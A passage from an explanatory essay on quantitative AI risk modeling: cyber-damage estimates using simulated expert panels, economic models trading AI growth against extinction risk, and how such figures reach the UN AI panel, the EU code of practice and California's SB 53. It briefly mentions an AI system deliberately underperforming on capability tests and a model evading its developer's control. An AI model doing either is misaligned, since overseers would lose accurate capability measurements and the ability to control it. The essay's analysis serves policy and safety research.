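The method also doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although better odds should attract more of them. If the rise in the chance of success to 0.6 brought in 25 more groups, the damage would be $467 million instead of $311 million.

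Adding such links between parameters is difficult because the number of possible links grows faster than the number of parameters, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters have 45. Most current models assume the parameters are unrelated, even though an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Estimating the links would also give the parties more numbers to dispute.

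### Results from the nine cyber models

With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, estimated yearly damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate for phishing by amateurs increased the most. None of the four main parameters explained the increases across all scenarios, though attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. With AI that could solve every benchmark task, the estimates were much higher and generally more spread out.

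Estimated damage fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But the experts' ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which removes the high values and lowers the average. Part of the apparent fall therefore comes from how a language model expresses uncertainty.

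The companion study also ran the simulated experts on the scenario that the nine human specialists had covered. The simulated estimates of probabilities differed from the human ones by 6 percent on average. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70 percent. These differences compounded, so the two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

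The human estimates were also very lopsided. Their average was above the range containing the middle half of the results, so a minority of very high draws largely determined the average. A regulator who compares the average with a threshold could reach a different conclusion from one who uses the median.

The models assume that attackers can get around any safeguards on the AI system and that defenders don't respond with new measures, which probably makes the estimates too high. But the method handles rare, extremely costly attacks poorly, which may make the estimates too low. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers for now. They published the numbers so that critics can say which ones they dispute.

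### How far human and simulated experts agree

An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should be less certain of it. To test this, the companion study calculated the correlation between the width of each specialist's ranges and their distance from the group average. Across the nine specialists, the correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some were much better than others at recognizing when they might be wrong. One specialist gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

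Whole panels can also differ. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) examines an earlier study by Murray's team in which two panels estimated the chance that criminals could develop working malware with AI's help. Both panels gave higher estimates for more capable AI, but their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. In the invented example, if one panel put the probability of every step at 0.5 and another put it at 0.666, the resulting estimates of yearly damage would differ by a factor of 4.2.

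Lorenz and Fritz put the same questions to simulated panels. One using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5 points on average, and one using Claude Opus 4.1 differed by 12.8. Both were closer to the first human panel than the second human panel was, but this is a weak standard because the two human panels disagreed so much.

They also tested the simulated experts on a question with a known answer, by hiding one AI system's score on a security benchmark and asking the panels to predict it from other systems' scores. The same two language models did well, with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 points. But the true score fell within the range the simulated experts considered plausible in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting one test score from similar ones is also much easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware.

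Discussion makes simulated experts look more certain than they should be. When five simulated specialists ran on the same language model, their estimates differed by 2.4 points at first and by 0.5 points after they saw a summary of one another's arguments. When the same specialist ran on different language models, its estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and still by 4.4 points afterward. The person who chooses the language model therefore has more influence on the result than the person who writes the descriptions of the specialists.

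Ambiguous wording can matter just as much. The briefing for the ransomware study said that 30 percent of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, but the question was about the $550,000. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6 percent of the human median. Starting from the product makes an estimate 70 percent too low, so the same mistake may explain part of the gap in the companion study, which Fritz co-wrote.

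Simulated panels are most useful for their speed. Lorenz and Fritz used them to repeat a 2019 study in which 22 specialists had estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050 under high warming, the simulated panels' medians were about 65 millimeters, compared with 120 for the human panel. When Lorenz and Fritz added observations published since the original study, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates fell by 11 to 28 percent. Reconvening the human panel for such an update would take months. But a company or government could rerun a simulated panel with different wording or another language model until it got the estimate it wanted, and outsiders would see only the last run unless someone required it to disclose the others.

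Workshop participants also worried about circularity, since a language model would be estimating the danger of systems much like itself. They thought policymakers might distrust such estimates even if they were as accurate as human ones.

### Bayesian networks and bands

AI companies' safety frameworks already set loose thresholds, typically calling for extra safeguards once a system gives attackers "meaningful" or "material" help. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, object that such words are open to interpretation and that the thresholds allow nothing between risky and safe. The frameworks also tend to compare a new system with existing AI rather than with a world without AI, so each small increase in risk can look acceptable while the total keeps growing. A few thresholds are more exact. The AI company Magic, for example, set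 one at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks.

Jackson and colleagues propose setting thresholds with Bayesian networks. In these networks, each node is a variable with a probability for each possible state, and arrows show which variables influence which. Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, but mainly to multiply the probabilities of the steps in an attack. A network for setting thresholds could include defenses and other conditions, and analysts would update it as evidence arrives.

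Suppose experts estimate a 30 percent chance that a new AI system can write expert-quality scam messages. A scam campaign succeeds 20 percent of the time with such a system and 5 percent without it, so the overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent. The system then passes a test that 80 percent of capable systems and 20 percent of other systems pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is capable rises to 63 percent, and the chance of a successful campaign rises to 14.5 percent. A regulator with a threshold of 15 percent would see that the system was close to it, which a yes-or-no test would not show.

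Where data are scarce, the probabilities in this calculation come from experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a number of imaginary observations, with a larger number for a more confident expert. If an expert says 30 percent and the opinion counts as 20 observations, eight successes in ten real cases move the estimate to 47 percent. If it counts as 100 observations, the same cases move it only to 35 percent. An expert who overstates their confidence can therefore keep the estimate close to their opinion even when the evidence points elsewhere.

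Large networks also need many inputs. A node that depends on ten yes-or-no variables needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so the network can't directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other. Jackson and colleagues use phishing to illustrate the approach but don't propose a specific threshold.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) deliberately give up precision so that they can examine many more hazards in less detail. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They sort likelihoods into bands that differ by factors of ten and combine them with levels of severity to get a risk level from 0 to 9.

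Bands make many disputes pointless, but the parties would still have good reason to argue whenever an estimate was near a boundary. If one band covered damage from $100 million to $1 billion a year, the invented example would fall in it whether the chance at each step was 0.5 or 0.6. Lowering the chance from 0.5 to 0.47, though, would reduce the damage to $92 million, which is in the band below.

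### Checking the models against events

AI catastrophes haven't happened, so nobody can check a model of them against past events the way insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. The models are also supposed to help prevent the events that would test them. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe did not agree on what evidence should be enough to trust a model.

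Researchers can check parts of an AI risk model. They can vary each input to see which ones change the result, and concentrate on those. They can also run uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with AI than without it, and compare the results with the experts' estimates. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such studies take place. One of their models also predicts that ransomware attacks per group will rise once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and the rise should be large enough for security companies to notice. The cause would still be hard to establish, because AI systems and attackers' habits change at the same time.

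The workshop paper also warns that models covering only some of the ways AI could cause harm may give just a lower bound on total harm. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to build first, but it can't show that a system is safe.

Many participants thought the field should expect to need several models, as in climate science. Two models may give very different dollar amounts and still agree on which of three safeguards prevents the most harm, and an official can act on that. Where the models disagree, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most.

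However, using several models offers little protection against an error they all share. If testers fail to elicit everything an AI system can do, or the system deliberately underperforms, every model that relies on the test will underestimate harm. Murray and colleagues expect that in a large set of models, uncertainty about this problem could outweigh uncertainty about any other input.

### Matching the inputs with those of climate models

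Most of the disputed inputs in climate models have a rough equivalent in AI risk models.

| Climate model | AI risk model | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Damage function | Link from benchmark scores to harm | Temperature is a physical quantity, while a benchmark is a test that developers can train for |
| Omitted damages | Scenarios left out | The cyber models report each scenario separately and don't claim to give a total |
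| Value of a statistical life | Measuring harm in dollars | The cyber models count economic damage and don't price deaths separately |
| Temperature limit | Tolerable level of risk | Someone has to divide a general limit among scenarios |
| Discount rate | None | Each estimate covers a single year |

The link from benchmark scores to harm is the closest counterpart to the damage function. Both are mainly factual inputs, and both are least reliable at the high end, where there are no observations. The human specialists were less certain about more capable hypothetical AI systems, much as damage functions diverge at high temperatures. Economists have records of how past weather affected output, while the AI link depends almost entirely on opinion. However, new AI systems appear every few months, so evidence about the high end could arrive much sooner than evidence about a world 4 °C warmer.

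If someone adds up the results and treats the sum as the whole risk, leaving out a scenario understates the risk, just as leaving out a kind of climate damage does. But the choice of scenarios can also exaggerate the effect of AI, because the modelers looked for scenarios where they expected AI to help attackers.

How much risk to tolerate is a value judgement. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call risk tolerance a subjective question and leave it to policymakers. In the arrangement they outline, developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. US aviation regulators already use such a limit, requiring that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

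A limit on cyber damage would be similar to a temperature limit, except that a government would probably set it for all cyber damage, while each model covers one scenario. Suppose the limit is $1 billion a year and a model estimates $311 million a year for its scenario. If modelers decide that the scenario represents a quarter of all cyber damage, its share of the limit is $250 million and the estimate is too high. If they decide that it represents half, its share is $500 million and the estimate is within the limit. That decision looks technical and would probably attract less attention than the billion-dollar limit, but it can change the outcome just as much.

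Economic growth models that weigh the benefits of AI against the chance of a catastrophe need a discount rate, but the cyber models don't.

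## Economic models that weigh AI growth against catastrophe

The cyber models estimate a harm, and regulators decide how much of it is tolerable. A few economists have tried to calculate how much risk is tolerable by weighing the chance that AI wipes out humanity against the wealth it could bring. This requires a value for human life and often a discount rate, two of the most disputed inputs in climate economics.

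### When to switch the AI off

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published the following year, the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate of g a year but carries a yearly risk δ of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. If people survive, they keep the higher consumption forever. The best T is the one that maximizes:

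e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of surviving T years. The second, u(c), is the welfare a person gets from consuming c in a year, with death counted as zero.

Running the AI a little longer adds welfare at the rate g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the welfare from one extra dollar. It also puts u(c) at risk at the rate δ. Society should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the expected loss:

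u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today. A value of a statistical life of $10 million, spread over 40 remaining years, is $250,000 a year, while the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money.

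In Jones's main example, AI brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, so g/δ is 10. Society should run the AI until the value of a year of life, relative to a year's consumption, rises from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on η, the parameter in the Ramsey formula for how quickly an extra dollar loses value as consumption grows. Set today's consumption at 1. If η is 1 (logarithmic utility), a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, so ln c has to reach 4, which means consumption has to rise 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. If η is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4 percent chance of extinction.

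The table adds a yearly risk of 1.5 percent, calculated with the same formula.

| Yearly extinction risk | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 years, 33% chance of extinction | 4.5 years, 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years, 10% | 0.9 years, 1% |
| 2% | Never start | Never start |

Jones says the risk figures are "completely made up". With logarithmic utility, the best choice in Jones's model is to use AI for 40 years if the yearly extinction risk is 1 percent, and not to use it at all if the risk is 2 percent. Nobody can measure that risk precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent.

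The discount rate, which mattered greatly in climate models, cancels out of this model. The higher consumption and the loss from extinction both last forever, so discounting reduces them by the same proportion.

### Why one preference parameter matters so much

With η at 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. Forty years of AI would then give expected welfare of 0.67 × 10, or 6.7, which is above today's 6. With η at 2, welfare is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. The same forty years would then give 0.67 × 6.98, or 4.7, which is below today's level.

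Stern and Nordhaus used these same values of η, 1 and 2. A higher η usually weakens the case for cutting emissions now, but in Jones's model it strengthens the case for caution about AI. A government that used a high η to justify slower emission cuts would have trouble justifying a low one for AI.

The answer also depends on whose life is valued in the model. At a 2 percent yearly risk of extinction, the average American should never start the AI. But if their own consumption also grew by 10 percent a year, someone with half that consumption and an η of 2 would want the AI to run for about 5.4 years, with a total extinction risk of 10 percent. Lower values for poor people's lives, which made climate damage look smaller in the 1995 dispute, would here be a reason to accept a risk to everyone.

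Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that η matters even more. With a 3 percent discount rate and 30 percent growth from AI, their planner would accept a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction if η is 1, but only a 0.28 percent chance if η is 1.5. They conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

Much of that sharpness comes from the level of consumption at which welfare is set to zero, an input that a negotiator who checked only η and the discount rate would miss. Growiec and Prettner set it at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With η at 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with Jones's figure of 6. Using Jones's figure and keeping everything else the same raises the acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

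### Longer lives and later generations

In Jones's second model, the economy keeps growing at its ordinary 2 percent without AI, and the whole extinction risk comes at the moment AI is launched. AI may also halve the yearly death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking when η is 2.

| If AI brings | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
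|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Infinite consumption, with less discounting | 3.1% | 91.2% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because the ceiling on yearly welfare limits the value of extra money but not of extra years. Discounting the future less makes society more cautious if the death rate stays the same, since the future that a catastrophe would destroy counts for more, but it makes society much more willing to accept risk if AI extends lives.

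The reversal comes from the model's effective discount rate, which is pure time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. In the last row, this rate is 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent with it. A steady stream of welfare is therefore worth eleven times as much with AI, enough to justify a gamble with a one-in-eleven chance of survival.

Much of this value belongs to people who don't exist yet, because the population grows faster when deaths fall and the birth rate doesn't. In another of Jones's examples, the number of births each year is fixed, so doubling lifespans doubles the population. A planner who doesn't discount and cares only about the total number of years lived would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction in exchange. Anyone who thinks that ending humanity is worse than losing the same number of years through shorter lives would reject the trade.

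In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the effects on people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if AI-driven medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence at once then raises their life expectancy as long as the extinction risk is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If AI adds only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent. Because the added years come late, a 3 percent discount rate lowers the 97 percent limit to about 44 percent, assuming constant death rates. In many of the scenarios, though, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years while safety improves.

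Extinction risk can also act as a discount rate, as it did in Stern's review. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that this weakens the incentive to prevent extinction, because the more danger people expect later, the less they gain by removing a risk now. If humanity faces a 1 percent risk of extinction every year, it can expect to last about 100 more years, so removing a separate one-time risk of 1 percent saves one expected year. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, removing the same one-time risk saves ten expected years.

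Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that giving full weight to all future generations would justify reducing extinction risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, a policy democratic governments can't adopt. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more to reduce this risk.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

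Jones tested a similar claim in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). This model assumes that AI development goes ahead. The baseline assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The baseline also values a life at $10 million, sets η at 2 and the discount rate at about 1 percent, and gives no weight to future generations.

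Jones's answer is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one input at a time gives these results.

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

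The model multiplies the risk by the value of life, so halving either has the same effect. Someone who wants less spending on reducing the risk can therefore dispute either the risk estimate or the value placed on life. Across 10 million random combinations of inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them. The discount rate matters less than it does for carbon because the modeled loss is only ten years away.

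The spending figures in this March 2025 version seem too high given the paper's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per American. It lowers the risk of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth only about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The discrepancy is probably because the model measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years.

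If years are used for both, the first dollar spent in the baseline brings about 42 cents of benefit, so the best amount to spend is zero. At an extinction risk of 5 percent, the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Large spending may well be justified, but the case for it depends on a probability that nobody can check.

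### Setting limits instead of maximizing welfare

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe instead of putting a price on extinction. The model also limits development delays to 12 months, so that a rival can't catch up. Gan then examines whether a developer can stay within both limits.

In Gan's example, safety research has to cut the danger from the final system 57-fold. This would take 17.2 months at the expected pace if all computing power were devoted to it. Development can last at most 30 months, so no plan works if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as expected. If it is 69 percent as productive, one workable plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The 75 percent figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project,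 a forecasting group.

Whoever sets the ceiling makes the value judgment, as with a temperature limit in climate policy. Developers and regulators could still argue about how productive safety research is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, also question the assumption that stopping is safe. If dangerous technology already exists, faster growth can lower total risk by bringing safety technology sooner and by making society rich enough to pay for it. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people.

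### Whether expected value should decide

A more basic objection is that calculations of expected welfare should not settle a choice like this. Jones concedes that the models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner add that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or company heads who are unusually willing to take risks. Models that assume a planner with average preferences would then do little to predict that decision.

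Economists also choose a model's inputs partly by looking at the results they produce. In Jones's model, if η is 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this "unappealing" and sees it as consistent with economists' usual focus on higher values. Judging an ethical assumption by its implications is sensible, and Dasgupta tested Stern's in much the same way. But a model whose inputs were chosen to avoid reckless results can't provide independent evidence for caution.

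In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter objected that Bostrom's calculation had "close to zero relevance for policy" and that people would quote it in favor of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that counting only existing people was one part of a fuller view, not a position to endorse on its own. The commenter's worry is reasonable, because people can quote a result without its caveat, as they can with the DICE damage function. But Metcalf and Stock defended the social cost of carbon by arguing that declining to pick a figure is also a choice, and that argument applies here too.

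None of these papers reports a government using its model, and there seems to be no public case of it. US agencies already value a life at around $10 million in safety rules, so an official applying Jones's method would have that input, but there is no comparable official figure for the probability of extinction.

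## Where AI risk estimates reach regulators and diplomats

Climate negotiators fought over models because the wording of a summary or the cost of a rule depended on them. So far, less depends on estimates of AI risk, but the four documents in the table could change this.

| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | What its numbers decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel's reports | 40 appointed experts | The panel | Nothing directly |
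| International AI Safety Report | A chair and independent writers | The chair | Nothing directly |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts | The European Commission and member states | Developers set their own risk tiers |
| California's SB 53 | State legislators | The legislature and governor | Which companies and harms the law covers |

The numbers with direct legal force mostly measure a developer's computing use or revenue, and none is an estimate of how likely its system is to cause harm.

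### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and it may not cover military uses of AI.

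No clause in the resolution lets governments amend or reject the report, although they can do both with an IPCC summary. The UN's *FAQ* also describes the findings as "not subject to UN review or approval". Under the resolution, the co-chairs brief the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views" and present the report at a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

Governments bargained over the independence of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel is run and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, the negotiators adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules. According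 to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the June draft already had fewer details than earlier versions and added the word "non-prescriptive".

The resolution passed by consensus, but the appointment of the panel's members in February 2026 went to a vote because the United States requested one. According to the UN, 117 countries voted in favor, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Inquirer reported that the United States also objected to the "nontransparent way" the members had been chosen. Ukraine supported the panel but suspected the Russian member of a conflict of interest. Two of the members are American.

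Governments still have indirect influence over the panel. Germany, Japan and Spain helped pay for its work, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, and the Assembly can reconsider its terms during a review due in 2027. The panel could therefore lose money or its mandate if it published an unwelcome estimate. This is an inference from the funding and review arrangements, and there seems to be no public evidence of such pressure.

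The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with more than 60 online meetings and three days together in Madrid. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on July 1 that the report was going to every government that morning and was open to the public (*Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

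The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" that none of them has to endorse in every detail. At the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), twelve days before the text was published, co-chair Maria Ressa said that 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center", so governments would be getting "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If she is right, the need for consensus can weaken a text even when diplomats don't negotiate it.

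Outsiders can't tell how much the panel's text changed to secure agreement. In February, Britain had urged the members to publish rules for handling differences of opinion. After the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that the report smoothed over disagreement and did not explain how the panel decides when members disagree. They also thought it unclear whether governments filter the text. The resolution gives governments no formal power to filter it, but informal pressure would be harder to rule out without published records.

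The report contains few numbers that governments could dispute as they disputed the value of a life. It cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. But it lists the misuse of AI for biological weapons among subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. The UN (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

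### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel and separate from it. Governments asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio is the UN panel's other co-chair.

For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had "full discretion" over the content. Experts nominated by governments and international organizations reviewed a draft but gave "technical feedback only". Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also sent comments, which the writers used where they thought appropriate.

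The rules for handling dissent come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The chair tries to reach consensus among the nominated experts and makes the final decision if that fails. Experts who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Unlike governments at the IPCC, they can't delay the text. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) confirms that the first full edition followed the agreed procedures. The government had planned to review those procedures before later editions.

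The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists nominees from 29 countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, and from the EU, the OECD and the UN. The United States, whose government has the most direct authority over the leading AI companies, is missing. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. They gave no public reason. The other governments and organizations commit to little by supporting the report, because it carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views.

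This edition uses forecasts and scenarios from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, but it makes no policy recommendations, so no decision follows from a particular figure. Quantitative risk models could easily appear in a later edition, since Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, whose team built the cyber models, was a chapter lead on this one.

Governments should be careful about treating the safety report and the UN panel's report as independent confirmations of the same finding. Bengio and two of the safety report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, sit on the UN panel, whose report cites the safety report. The overlap is understandable in a young field, but an error in one report could easily reach the other.

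### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission and member states then judged it adequate. Most of the leading Western developers signed at least the code's safety chapter, but Meta refused.

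Developers that sign the code have to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm, then estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. As Jackson and colleagues point out, the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and researchers don't agree on what they are.

The code also lets developers choose how to express a risk. A developer can report it as "moderate", place it in a grid of likelihood and severity, or give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. Two companies with nearly identical systems could therefore give answers that nobody can compare.

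The developer also sets the tolerable level of risk, at least at first. Each company defines its own risk tiers, decides which are acceptable and explains its reasons to the Commission's AI Office. Under the code, the company that has to meet the limit also proposes it and runs the model, whereas in the sulfur talks governments set the target and an outside institute ran the model.

The AI Office can challenge the company's reasoning, and the AI Act allows the Commission to fine developers from August 2026. Bargaining over AI risk inputs seems most likely to begin here, between one company and one regulator, and largely out of public view. This prediction is based on the incentives, since there is no public record yet of such a dispute.

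### The harm figures in California's law

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets numerical thresholds for harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

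Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from using models internally. The law does not set a probability at which a developer must delay a release, so a company can comply without calculating a probability.

The law's $1 billion threshold applies to a single incident, while the cyber models estimate expected damage per year. In the earlier invented example, yearly damage reaches $311 million with AI's help, but each attack costs only $20 million, far below the threshold. An attack with a 1 percent chance each year of causing $2 billion in damage would be large enough for the law to cover, but it adds only $20 million to expected yearly damage. Companies could also dispute what counts as one incident, for instance when the same malicious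 program hits a thousand businesses over several months.

Even a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion might not meet the definition, which covers cyberattacks that an AI model carries out without meaningful human oversight. But the cyber risk models mostly describe human criminals who use AI as a tool.

Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million a person, twice the value of a statistical life in Jones's models. Legislators probably didn't intend the comparison, because the 50 people include the seriously injured. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, set a $500 million threshold for some kinds of damage and referred to "mass casualties" without defining the term. Neither bill's figures appear to come from a risk model.

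### How computing power became a threshold

SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A common rule of thumb for large language models is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024, is roughly this size.

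| Rule | Threshold | Consequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶ | Report to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | Safety duties and liability | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties | Took effect in January 2026 |

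The EU threshold resulted from a hard negotiation. The European Parliament wanted binding rules for the large models that other products are built on. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. The December compromise put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission said at the time that the heavier duties covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

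Some of the lobbying around the EU AI Act is well documented. *Time* magazine published a 2022 paper in which OpenAI told EU officials that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system. The French company Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, publicly argued for regulating applications rather than the underlying models.

There seems to be no public record of anyone asking for 10²⁵ in order to spare European companies, though both models the Commission named were American. Negotiators who only wanted to cover the most advanced models of 2023 could have chosen the same figure.

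In California, too, the documents show pressure on the bill more clearly than pressure on the number. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a public letter in August 2024, mainly because it wanted federal rules instead. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made several of them. They also added the $100 million cost test, which the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, cited to reassure startups. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the ones it covered.

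Computing power is easier for regulators to use than an estimate of harm because a developer can calculate it before training begins and a regulator can check it against records. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler therefore defended it in 2024 as a first filter for identifying models that need closer study. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, responded to such proposals by arguing that the relationship between computing power and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly.

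Hooker's objection has become stronger. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. Some of these techniques let the model use more computing power when answering, and the thresholds do not count that computing power. A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold.

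The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold, and it lets a developer whose model exceeds it argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. These provisions make the rule more accurate, but they also reopen the argument about harm that a simple count of operations was supposed to avoid.

### The diplomatic openings of late 2026

Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how the UN brought its 193 member states together in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue, informed by the panel's report. In September, Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed on their own AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. After meeting President Xi in November, President Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

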